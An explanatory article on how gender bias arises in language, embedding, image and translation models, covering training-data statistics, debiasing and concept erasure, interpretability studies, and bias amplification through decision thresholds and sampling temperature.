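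Researchers still use these sets. In late 2025, Girrbach and colleagues described LAION-400M as popular in academic work, although it consists of links to images, some of which have disappeared. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) built a new set of 19 million captioned images from LAION material and again used a score for visual appeal to decide which pictures to keep.

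### From the Dolma corpus to the OLMo model

The language model OLMo 7B was trained on Dolma, a public collection of about three trillion tokens of text, so Thaler and colleagues could compare the model's training text with its output. For each of 220 occupations, they took a sample of 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted gendered words, such as "she" or "uncle", in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations leaned female.

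They then had the model write about each occupation, using 23 prompts such as "On a typical day, the plumber". They tried four settings for how the model picks its next word and generated 50 texts for each combination. A text counted as female if all its gendered words were female, and the researchers discarded texts with mixed or no gendered words. They repeated this with two post-trained versions of the model, for a total of more than three million texts.

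| | Women's share compared with Dolma | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | | 25 points |
| Base model | 8.5 points lower | 35 points |
| After training on example answers | 10.5 points higher | 21 points |
| After further training on preferences | 27.1 points higher | 25 points |

Occupations with a higher share of women in Dolma, the training corpus, also had a higher share in the base model's texts, whatever the prompt or setting. But women appeared even less often in the model's texts than in Dolma. Their share fell most in farming, fishing and forestry, by 15.7 percentage points, and rose only in cleaning.

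Part of this drop may arise because the researchers counted individual words in Dolma but whole texts in the outputs. Suppose a model copies a corpus in which 30 percent of the gendered words are female, and writes texts with two gendered words each, chosen independently. Then 9 percent of its texts will be all female and 49 percent all male. Once the mixed texts are discarded, women's share is 16 percent, even though 30 percent of the model's gendered words are still female. Real texts usually use several gendered words for the same person, so the distortion should be smaller, but it still lowers women's share.

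The base model is therefore only partly a mirror. It preserves much of the real division between women's and men's jobs but understates the number of women in them. Dolma already contained fewer women than US labour statistics would suggest for most occupations, and the base model's texts contained fewer still.

Post-training reversed the shortage of women but kept some of the stereotypes. In the final version of the model, women's share was 52 percentage points higher than in Dolma for life and social scientists, but only 10 points higher for construction workers and 7 points higher for installation and repair workers. The model was as far from an even split as Dolma, but it overrepresented women in most occupations.

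The post-training data does not obviously explain such a large change. In the example answers, 61 percent of the gendered associations with occupations were male. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the answers still helped because they were more balanced than Dolma. The preference data, which pairs better answers with worse ones, may have helped too, since the preferred answers leaned less towards men than the rejected ones.

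The prompts may also account for some of the change. The base model had to continue a sentence, while the post-trained versions received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber", and even the same model may describe different people in response to these two kinds of prompt. But *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found a similar puzzle in the later OLMo 3. The example answers had only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, too few to explain how much more often the model wrote about women after post-training.

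## How models store gender associations, and what happens when they are removed

The more often OLMo's training text linked an occupation with women, the more often the model wrote about women in that occupation. OLMo doesn't use its training text when it writes, so its parameters must store this link. How models learn such associations is easiest to follow in older, simpler models that keep one fixed embedding per word, because researchers have worked out much of the mathematics that connects word counts to those embeddings.

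### From word counts to positions

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

P(x, y) is the probability of finding the two words within a short distance of each other, such as ten words, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of finding each word at all. A PMI of zero means that the words occur together exactly as often as they would by chance.

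Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, measure a word's gender association as the difference between two PMI values. The word's own frequency cancels out, which leaves a simple ratio:

PMI(nurse, she) − PMI(nurse, he) = log [ P(nurse | she) / P(nurse | he) ]

Suppose a text contains "she" 10,000 times and "he" 20,000 times, and "nurse" occurs near 300 uses of "she" and 100 uses of "he". "Nurse" is then near 3 percent of the uses of "she" and 0.5 percent of the uses of "he". These rates differ by a factor of six, so the gap in PMI is log 6 (about 1.79). The raw counts differ only by a factor of three, or log 3 (about 1.10), so comparing them would understate the association because "he" is twice as common in the text. Valentini and colleagues found that in the 2014 English Wikipedia, "nurse" was 3.73 times as likely to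 occur near female words such as "she" and "daughter" as near male ones.

Counting can also mislead because writers tend to leave out what readers will assume. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". Counting only such phrases would suggest that most nurses are men.

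An embedding replaces the counts with a list of perhaps 300 numbers for each word. The numbers work as coordinates, so each word becomes an arrow in a space with 300 dimensions. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, describe what standard methods such as word2vec learn. Imagine a table with a row and a column for every word, in which each entry is roughly the PMI of two words. Training finds the strongest patterns in this table and gives each word one coordinate per pattern. With enough dimensions, the coordinates can approximately reproduce the table. Multiplying the matching coordinates of two words and adding up the results (their inner product, written with a dot) then gives roughly their PMI, so in the example above

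nurse · she − nurse · he ≈ log 6

In other words, the arrow for "nurse" points more towards "she" than towards "he".

Real embeddings have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so they keep mainly the patterns that many words share. This makes an association hard to remove by editing the text. Embeddings place the months of the year in a circle, and they still did so after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. The circle survived because many other words also depend on the season. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports that analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" also survive the removal of the counts for the word pairs that form them.

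Neither study tested stereotypes, but their results suggest that deleting every sentence containing both "nurse" and "she" would leave much of the association intact, because "nurse" would still appear in the same contexts as other words that occur near "she".

### A test borrowed from psychology

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people pair concepts. Most people, for example, pair flowers with pleasant words faster than with unpleasant ones. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted the test to embeddings. *Science* published the final version in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

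The adapted test replaces reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two words' arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a word w and two lists of words A and B, the association score is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test then compares this score across two further lists, X and Y:

effect size = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

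Suppose a test compares eight female names and eight male names with a list of family words and a list of career words. If "Amy" has an average cosine of 0.40 with the family words and 0.25 with the career words, its score is the difference, 0.15. The effect size is positive when the female names have a higher average score than the male names, and it can't exceed 2.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the test on GloVe, a widely used embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The effect size was 1.81 for the association of female names with family and male names with career. It was 1.06 for female words with the arts and male words with mathematics, and 1.24 when science replaced mathematics. Across 50 occupations, the gender association of the occupation's name in the embedding also correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women among US workers in that job.

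An effect size of 1.81 means that the two lists of names barely overlap in their scores, but Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the figures with those from human subjects. The occupation result also depends on the training text. When Valentini and colleagues repeated it with embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the correlation was 0.71, and plain PMI gave a similar correlation of 0.69.

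Embeddings can even produce a gender association where none exists. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found that bias scores based on two common embedding methods tend to make frequent words look male. The scores still depended on frequency after the researchers shuffled the text at random, which should destroy any real association. Scores based on pointwise mutual information (PMI) did not depend on frequency, though they leaned slightly male throughout. Two bias metrics can therefore give different results for the same text.

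Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that no algorithm can remove prejudice on its own. An embedding learns to associate women with family in the same way as it learns to associate flowers with pleasantness, and recognizing which association is harmful requires knowledge of society. People who want to remove gender bias from an embedding therefore have to decide which associations to remove.

### Subtracting the gender direction

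Bolukbasi and colleagues used a word list to decide which words should keep their gender associations in a word2vec embedding trained on Google News. The embedding completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They aimed to keep gender in words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" or "queen", and remove it from all others. They started with 218 gendered words taken from dictionary definitions and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. They acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective.

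To find where the embedding stored gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's. A single direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences, although they were not parallel, partly because words have other meanings (one can "man" a station). They called this the gender direction and represented it by a vector g of length 1. For a word vector w, also of length 1, the inner product w · g measures how far the word leans towards female or male.

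The occupations "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end of the line from "she" to "he", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male end. Occupations' positions on this line had a correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' judgements of which jobs are stereotypically female or male.

To neutralise a word, the method subtracts its component along g and rescales the result to length 1:

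new w = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The double bars stand for the length of an arrow. Suppose that, in two dimensions, g is (1, 0) and "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8). Its component along g is 0.6. Subtracting that component leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling gives (0, 1), which has no component along g. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word, such as "babysit", is equally close to both.

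Altering the embedding seemed to reduce stereotyping. Bolukbasi and colleagues had the original and altered embeddings each generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he", and ten crowd workers judged each analogy. The share that at least half of the workers called stereotyped fell from 19 to 6 percent. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", while the altered one gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies barely changed.

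Bolukbasi and colleagues also described what they called indirect bias, which this measure misses. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", even though none of the three words refers to gender. They calculated that the gender direction accounted for 67 percent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". Their method moved "receptionist" down the list of jobs closest to "softball", but they had no way to check how much indirect bias remained in the embedding as a whole.

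### Why words still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that a great deal of gender bias remained in word embeddings after debiasing. They tested the Google News embedding from Bolukbasi and colleagues and another from Zhao and colleagues, who had tried to remove the bias during training. Zhao and colleagues' method pushes gender information into the last coordinate of each word's vector, which users can then leave out.

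Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most female and 500 most male words in each original embedding, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They used a clustering program to sort the words into two groups by position alone. In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict whether each had originally leaned female or male, and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tests.

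| | Bolukbasi: before | Bolukbasi: after | Zhao: ordinary training | Zhao: altered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster matching their original gender lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Words the classifier got right | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

This happens because subtracting g changes only one direction out of 300. "Nurse" ends up equally far from "she" and "he", but it stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which also leaned female before the subtraction. Most pairs of words remain about as similar as they were. An embedding spreads each association over the positions of many words, which is also what held the months in a circle.

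Some of the remaining clusters may reflect topic rather than gender. The most male words included "rookie", "training camp" and "knee surgery", and the most female ones included "petite", "bra" and "diets". A program could separate sport from clothing without using gender. Using the embedding to sort CVs could still cause harm. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a classifier trained on biased hiring records could learn to penalise one group of words and extend the penalty to nearby words. It would then disadvantage women whether the words had clustered by gender or by topic.

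### What erasing a concept guarantees

Later methods, known as concept erasure, have a stricter goal. They alter embeddings that people have labelled, for instance as female or male, until a certain kind of classifier can no longer recover the labels. One approach trains a classifier to predict gender, removes the direction it relied on, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats the process. LEACE, a method by Belrose and colleagues, achieves the same goal in a single calculation. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) lists LEACE among the debiasing techniques that are becoming more popular because they avoid costly retraining.

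LEACE changes the embeddings as little as possible while making the average embedding of the female group equal to that of the male group. A linear predictor multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. Once the averages match, a linear predictor of gender can't achieve a lower average loss than a predictor that ignores the embedding. This is a mathematical result, so it holds for every linear predictor.

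The guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose that after erasure one coordinate is −1 for half of the female words, +1 for the other half, and 0 for every male word. Both groups average 0, so a linear predictor learns nothing from the coordinate. But the rule "female unless the coordinate is 0" classifies every word correctly. Gonen and Goldberg used a nonlinear classifier that can learn such rules, so a linearly erased embedding could still fail their test. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, and could in principle recover gender information that linear erasure hides from linear classifiers.

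The examples used to compute an erasure also affect what it removes. If developers use only female and male names, the erasure may leave gender cues in descriptions of hobbies or career gaps. Even a perfect erasure would not correct biased ratings in the records used to train a hiring model.

### Tracing gender through a language model

A modern language model starts with an embedding of each word and passes it through a stack of layers, which adjust it to the rest of the sentence. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other words, and neurons, which respond to particular patterns. A classifier may be able to detect gender in a layer's output, but that alone doesn't prove the model uses the information when it picks its next word.

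In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) changed the inside of a model and observed how its output changed. Causal mediation analysis comes from research on cause and effect in fields such as medicine. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The aspirin is called a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 as mediators between the input and the next word.

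They began with a sentence such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". GPT-2 gave "he" 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. They then replaced "nurse" with "man". The probabilities became 31.5 and 2.4 percent, and the ratio rose to about 13.1. The total effect of the change is the proportional increase in the ratio:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

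The researchers then split this effect into indirect and direct parts. To find the indirect effect of a neuron, they left "nurse" in the sentence but set that neuron to the value it has when the word is "man". If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, for example, the indirect effect would be 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1. To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". This shows how much of the change reaches the output by other routes.

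Vig and colleagues applied the method to 2,873 sentences about 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in an untrained copy with random parameters, which confirms that training creates the gender difference. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were mostly in the word embeddings and the first layer after them.

The experiments on attention heads used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A model that links "she" to the nurse favours the continuation "was caring", and one that links it to the farmer favours "was screaming". Changing 10 of the model's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the most important were in the middle layers. One head linked the pronoun to the stereotypical person, and another linked it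 to the other person.

When the researchers replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of singular "they", the effects were smaller and more evenly spread over the layers. The researchers infer that GPT-2 had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference.

Even if a handful of heads and neurons carry most of the effect, switching them off may not be an easy way to remove the bias. A model should prefer "he" after "The man said that", so a neuron with a large indirect effect in the experiment may carry the stereotype about nurses, the ordinary meaning of "man", or both.

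### Gender information that models need

A model that lost all information about gender could not reliably complete "The woman is nice, isn't" with "she". In languages such as French and German, it would also get articles and adjectives wrong, since these must agree with the noun's gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues point to the idiom "to grandfather a regulation", which does not work with "grandmother". Making the two words interchangeable would erase that difference, so they also offer a gentler version of their method.

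Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted their embedding to keep the analogy linking ovarian cancer with "she" and prostate cancer with "he", and it did. A medical system needs information about a patient's organs and may need information about sex differences in symptoms or drug doses, but pronouns are an imperfect guide to a patient's body. A trans man may have ovaries, so a system that inferred his cancer risks from "he" could miss his risk of ovarian cancer. Recording the relevant facts directly would be safer than relying on a gender association in the embedding.

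Veloso and Schütze tested whether Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B store gender stereotypes separately from factual knowledge about gender. They wrote English prompts in which gender follows from the meaning of a word, such as "woman" or "sister", and others in which it follows only from a stereotype, such as "nurse" or "nurturing person". They also classed first names as factual, which is debatable given how many names people of different genders share.

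For each kind of prompt, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that reproduces at least 80 percent of the model's behaviour. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama, the circuit for guessing gender from stereotyped descriptions could fully reproduce the model's performance at stating gender from a pronoun. Single neurons also had several uses. One neuron in OLMo's last layer contributed to predicting pronouns from words like "woman", from names and from stereotyped occupations. It pushed words such as "spokesman" and "handsome" in one direction and "she", "her" and "woman" in the other.

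Veloso and Schütze then switched off the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers. The table shows the probability Llama assigned to the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they" or "person".

| Neurons switched off | Stereotyped prompts: expected / opposite / neutral | Factual prompts: expected / opposite / neutral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% / 28.9% / 3.4% | 91.5% / 7.2% / 1.3% |
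| 10 | 63.6% / 26.4% / 10.0% | 90.1% / 7.9% / 2.0% |
| 50 | 47.0% / 23.8% / 29.2% | 79.9% / 12.4% / 7.8% |

With 50 neurons turned off, Llama relied less on stereotypes, and neutral words became more likely instead. But it also became more likely to call a woman "he". A test made up only of stereotyped prompts would detect the improvement but not these pronoun errors, and Veloso and Schütze warn that common bias tests have this limitation.

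The researchers conclude that stereotyped and factual gender are "severely entangled". The circuits support this, but the table suggests that the two could be partly separated. When the researchers switched off neurons chosen without regard for factual gender, the expected answer lost 21 points on stereotyped prompts and 12 on factual ones. A method that spared neurons important to both might do better. The study covers only English and two fairly small models, so it is unclear how far the overlap extends to larger models or to languages with grammatical gender.

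### Whether written reasoning changes the bias inside

Another approach is to leave the parameters unchanged and prompt the model to reason in writing before it answers. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this step-by-step prompting reduces or increases social bias. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, May 2026) tested how such prompting affects both the answers and the inner workings of five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

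The study used gender questions from four existing bias tests and gave each question three possible answers: a stereotyped one, one that went against the stereotype, and one such as "Cannot be determined". The last answer was always right because the questions never contained enough information. The model answered at once in one condition and wrote out its reasoning first in the other, where the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step".

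| Right answers, without → with written reasoning | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 43% → 76% | 22% → 31% | 32% → 40% | 46% → 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% → 95% | 65% → 79% | 60% → 60% | 69% → 83% |
| Qwen-7B | 98% → 97% | 95% → 93% | 82% → 75% | 71% → 74% |
| Qwen-32B | 100% → 100% | 97% → 93% | 78% → 69% | 92% → 90% |
| QwQ (trained to reason) | 97% → 99% | 85% → 68% | 64% → 64% | 78% → 77% |

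Written reasoning helped the two models that started with the lowest scores on BBQ, but mostly left the others unchanged or made them worse. Pearman and colleagues write that it consistently lowered QwQ's share of right answers, but their figures show a drop on only two of the four tests. On StereoSet, QwQ got the same share right with and without written reasoning, but with it the remaining answers leaned more towards the stereotype, rising from 0.35 to 0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1. Llama's score on BBQ rose by 33 points with written reasoning even though its parameters were unchanged, so stored associations alone do not determine how much bias a user encounters.

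The researchers measured whether each attention head in the three Qwen-family models, including QwQ, attended more to the stereotyped option or to the opposite one. A few clusters of heads attended much more to whichever of the two the model went on to choose, and showed little preference when it chose "Cannot be determined". Written reasoning made attention more balanced overall, but it did not reliably reduce the imbalance in those clusters.

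Pearman and colleagues also trained probes, small neural networks that predict from a model's internal state which of the three answers it will choose. Most probes succeeded, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning, and in layers with little biased attention as well as layers with a lot. The researchers conclude that gender bias remains in the model's representations and that the reasoning corrects it only on the surface.

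That conclusion goes further than the probes can support. A model that is about to give a stereotyped answer must represent that answer somewhere, so a probe may be detecting the decision rather than a lasting gender association. Probing also shows only that information is present, which led Vig and colleagues to intervene in the model instead. A more convincing test would be to replace a model's internal state after written reasoning with its state from a direct answer, and see whether the stereotyped answers came back.

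Three of the researchers labelled 257 samples of the models' written reasoning by hand, and they trained classifiers to label about 27,000 more. Logically sound reasoning was about as common before biased answers as before right ones. The right answers differed in that the model noted the missing information and declined to choose. Explicitly biased statements appeared only in response to SocioEconomicQA, the one test published after all five models had finished training. Some reasoning about BBQ questions repeated text from other parts of BBQ word for word. Pearman and colleagues therefore suspect that the models had learned to be careful with familiar tests. Familiarity probably explains part of the high scores on BBQ, but it can't explain why written reasoning raised Llama's and Mistral's scores on SocioEconomicQA, which neither model had seen.

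## How choosing the likeliest output enlarges differences

Bias amplification is a gender difference in a model's outputs that is larger than the one in its training data. Even a model that has learned exactly how many women and men do each job can amplify bias at the last step, when the system turns probabilities into a single answer.

### Why accuracy favours the majority

Suppose 70 percent of the nurses in a dataset are women, and a program has to label each nurse as a woman or a man without knowing anything else about them. If it always answers "woman", it is right 70 percent of the time. If it instead answers "woman" for a random 70 percent of the nurses, it is right only about 58 percent of the time, because it correctly labels 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the nurses as women and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent as men. A program that maximises accuracy therefore labels all the nurses as women,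 although only 70 percent of them are.

The model behind the program may still estimate the probability correctly. The usual loss function for this kind of task is lowest, on average, when the model gives every nurse a 0.7 probability of being a woman. The jump to 100 percent comes from the decision threshold. If the program labels anyone with a probability above 0.5 as a woman, it labels every nurse as a woman.

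Most systems have some evidence to go on, such as a photograph, and better evidence reduces the amplification. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) gives a formula for how much even the best possible classifier amplifies an imbalance when the evidence for each group follows a bell curve. Let p be women's share of the data, and let D be the distance between the average woman and the average man on the evidence, in standard deviations. The share of people the classifier labels as women exceeds p by

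1 − p − (1 − p) Φ(β + D/2) − p Φ(β − D/2), where β = −log(p / (1 − p)) / D

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. With p = 0.7, the formula gives these results:

| Distance D | Labelled as women | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 100% | 70% |
| 1 | 83% | 75% |
| 2 | 73% | 86% |
| 3 | 71% | 94% |

The classifier makes most of its errors on the minority. At a distance of 1, it recognises 91 percent of the women but only 36 percent of the men.

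### Temperature in generated text

A language model gives every possible next token v a score z(v). A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how strongly the model favours high scores. Gadhia and colleagues use the standard formula in their study of OLMo 3:

P(v) = exp(z(v) / τ) / sum of exp(z(u) / τ) over all tokens u

This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the only options are "she", with a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1, and "he", with 0.3. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "she" is

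0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

A 70 to 30 split has become about 84 to 16. At 0.2, the lowest of the four temperatures that Gadhia and colleagues tested, it would be about 99 to 1, and close to zero the model would almost always write "she". A temperature of 2 would narrow the split to about 60 to 40. The temperature doesn't change the model's parameters, so two companies could use the same model and get different gender gaps. A low temperature can widen gaps like the one between Dolma and the OLMo base model, and text generated at a low temperature can carry the wider gap into later training data.

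### Amplification in image labelling

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured amplification in two systems that labelled photographs. One named the activity in a picture and the person doing it, and the other listed the objects in a picture and the person's gender. For each activity or object, the researchers calculated men's share of the people pictured with it:

b(cooking, man) = c(cooking, man) / [c(cooking, man) + c(cooking, woman)]

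Men were 33 percent of the people cooking in the training data but 16 percent in the system's labels for new pictures. Their share of the people serving fell from 40 to 12 percent, and their share of those tuning something rose from 88 to 100 percent.

The share of whichever gender was in the majority rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities and 3.6 points across 66 objects. Where that share was already at least 70 percent, the average rise was 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 points for objects. But only 46 percent of the activities showed any amplification, and in the rest the share stayed the same or fell.

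Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the labels for a set of pictures together, aiming to keep each gender ratio within 5 points of the training ratio. On test pictures, this cut the amplification from 4.2 to 2.5 points for activities and from 4.0 to 2.1 for objects, with almost no loss of performance.

A simpler change worked better for the objects. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) reanalysed the same predictions and found that the system had labelled 75.6 percent of people as men when 71.2 percent were. They moved the threshold for "man" until the two shares matched, and the amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Nearly all of the average amplification in this system therefore depended on the threshold. They did not repeat the test on the activities.

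Wang and Russakovsky also criticise the 2017 score for combining two different errors. A system might see a keyboard and wrongly guess that the person is a man, or see a man and wrongly guess that the object is a keyboard. They measure each error separately, with a hat marking the system's prediction (G is gender and T is the object):

P(Ĝ = man | T = keyboard) − P(G = man | T = keyboard) = 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08

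P(T̂ = keyboard | G = man) − P(T = keyboard | G = man) = 0.0020 − 0.0032 = −0.0012

The system predicted men too often in pictures with keyboards, but predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men. The error came from its guesses about gender, so better keyboard recognition would not have helped much. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that many systems could stop guessing gender, for example by writing "person" in captions.

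The older score can even get the direction of a bias wrong. It links an object with men if more than half of the people pictured with it are men. Men were 56 percent of the people pictured with ovens, but the dataset had about 2.5 times as many men as women, so ovens were associated with women. When the system reduced men's share by 10 points, it strengthened that association, but the score showed a reduction in bias.

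In another experiment, Wang and Russakovsky hid the people in the pictures, partly with noise or completely, and trained new systems to predict objects and gender. Amplification from objects to gender rose from 2.7 points with the original pictures to 4.3 with noise and 4.9 with the people fully hidden. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. This pattern fits the bell-curve formula, because a system with less evidence of a person's gender relies more on what is common in the data.

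The newer measures have faults too. *DPA* (2024) shows that the measure of amplification from gender to object is always zero if the training data are balanced, no matter how biased the predictions are. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) reports that an established measure for image captions can give inconsistent results depending on which model embeds the sentences.

The result also depends on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model called FitBERT fill in pronouns for people in various occupations, then compared its answers with several baselines. The score was 13.7 points against an even split between "he" and "she", 3.7 points against Wikipedia and −12.5 points against US labour statistics. Wikipedia was part of the model's training text, so the 3.7-point score comes closest to measuring amplification in the strict sense. A score of zero does not show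 that a system is fair, since a perfect copy of an unfair dataset would also score zero.

### When models amplify

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran controlled experiments with artificial groups instead of women and men. They divided small pictures into two classes and inverted some of them, like photographic negatives. They varied how much more common inverted pictures were in one class than the other, then checked whether the trained models exaggerated the link between inversion and class. The models showed no amplification when inverted pictures were equally common in both classes. Otherwise, amplification generally grew with the strength of the link, until the link was nearly perfect and there was little left to exaggerate.

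Amplification was greater in the smallest and largest models than in mid-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suspect that small models rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large models can learn both inversion and the content of the picture, and use inversion to become more confident. Amplification was strongest early in training, fell as the models learned to recognise the content, and rose slightly near the end. When the researchers swapped the roles of group and class, making the group harder to recognise, the models weakened the link between the two early in training.

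If the same holds for photographs of people, amplification is most likely when hair and clothing are easier to recognise than what the person is doing. The experiments did not test this, but they suggest that a developer who tunes a model only for accuracy can miss the version that amplifies least. When Hall and colleagues varied regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, the most accurate model had a weaker penalty than the one that amplified least.

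Class imbalance can make the early phase of training last much longer, according to Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They write the total loss L as the sum of the loss on a majority group and the loss on a minority group:

L = L₁ + L₀

If the minority is small, almost any adjustment that reduces L also reduces L₁, so training first moves towards a "stereotypical" model that fits only the majority. The loss is almost flat near this model, so progress towards one that fits everyone is slow. In one experiment, the minority made up about 3 percent of the images. After reaching the stereotypical model, training took another 469 passes through the data on average to reach the one that fitted everyone, although the distance between the two models was only 0.6 percent of the overall size of the parameters. A developer who stops training when the average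 loss has levelled off could easily end up with the stereotypical model.

Training on equal numbers of women and men may not prevent amplification either. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) measure amplification by comparing one model for everybody with separate models for each group. Suppose separate models have an average error of 10 for women and 12 for men, while a shared model has 10 and 16. The gap grows from 2 to 6, giving a ratio of 6 / 2 = 3, and any ratio above 1 counts as amplification. For simplified models that can be analysed mathematically, they show that amplification can happen even when the groups are the same size, that stopping training at the right time may avoid it, and that a larger model does not always close the gap. Because this definition concerns errors, a model can amplify bias in this sense without exaggerating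 any stereotype.

### Translation into languages that mark gender

A translation program often has to choose a gender that the original text leaves open. Hungarian, for example, uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) translated Hungarian sentences about occupations into English with Google Translate. They found bias against both genders, but much more often against women. The pronouns chosen matched people's perceptions of the jobs more closely than they matched employment statistics.

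Translating from English into Greek or French poses a similar problem, because most job titles in those languages have masculine and feminine forms. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor, a nurse, a CEO, a secretary, a plumber and a cleaner entering a bar. In Greek, Google Translate made the doctor, CEO and plumber men, and the nurse, secretary and cleaner women.

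No single translation of this kind is wrong, so the researchers looked for patterns across many texts. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 9,805 short English texts that mention an occupation without indicating gender, covering all 436 occupations in an international classification. Experts removed unsuitable texts. Six systems translated the texts into French and Greek, and Claude identified the gender in each translation. In a separate test, it was more than 98 percent accurate at this task.

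The researchers' measure compares how often a system uses a gendered form with a reference rate:

GRAPE = (observed share − reference share) / reference share

With a reference of 50 percent, a score of 1 for masculine forms means the system always used them. The table converts the French scores back into percentages. The last three columns use ratings of occupational stereotypes from 1975.

| Masculine forms in French | All occupations | Stereotypically male | Neutral | Stereotypically female |
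|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 96.0% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 54.5% |
| M2M100 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 71.0% |
| NLLB, smaller version | 96.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 53.5% |
| NLLB, larger version | 83.0% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 40.5% |
| EuroLLM | 93.0% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 93.5% | 97.5% | 93.0% | 38.5% |

The systems used masculine forms for neutral occupations almost as often as for stereotypically male ones. They mostly defaulted to the masculine, with exceptions for a few jobs such as nurse and midwife. In French, most systems even used masculine forms for administrative and specialised secretaries more than 80 percent of the time, although over 90 percent of the people in that group of jobs in France were women in 2023.

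Gender also varied little within individual occupations. On average, a system gave 374 of the 436 occupations the same gender in more than 80 percent of the texts, and 293 of them the same gender every time. Only about 30 occupations were more evenly split, with each gender appearing in 30 to 70 percent of the texts. Changing the type of text, for instance from a news report to a conversation, usually made little difference.

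Choosing the likeliest form would always give an occupation the same gender, since even a 60 to 40 preference then becomes 100 to 0. However, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compared the translations with an even split and with the workforce, and did not measure the training text. French and Greek writers commonly use the masculine for a person of unknown gender, so the training text may already be mostly masculine. The results therefore show a large gender difference, but not how much of it the systems added.

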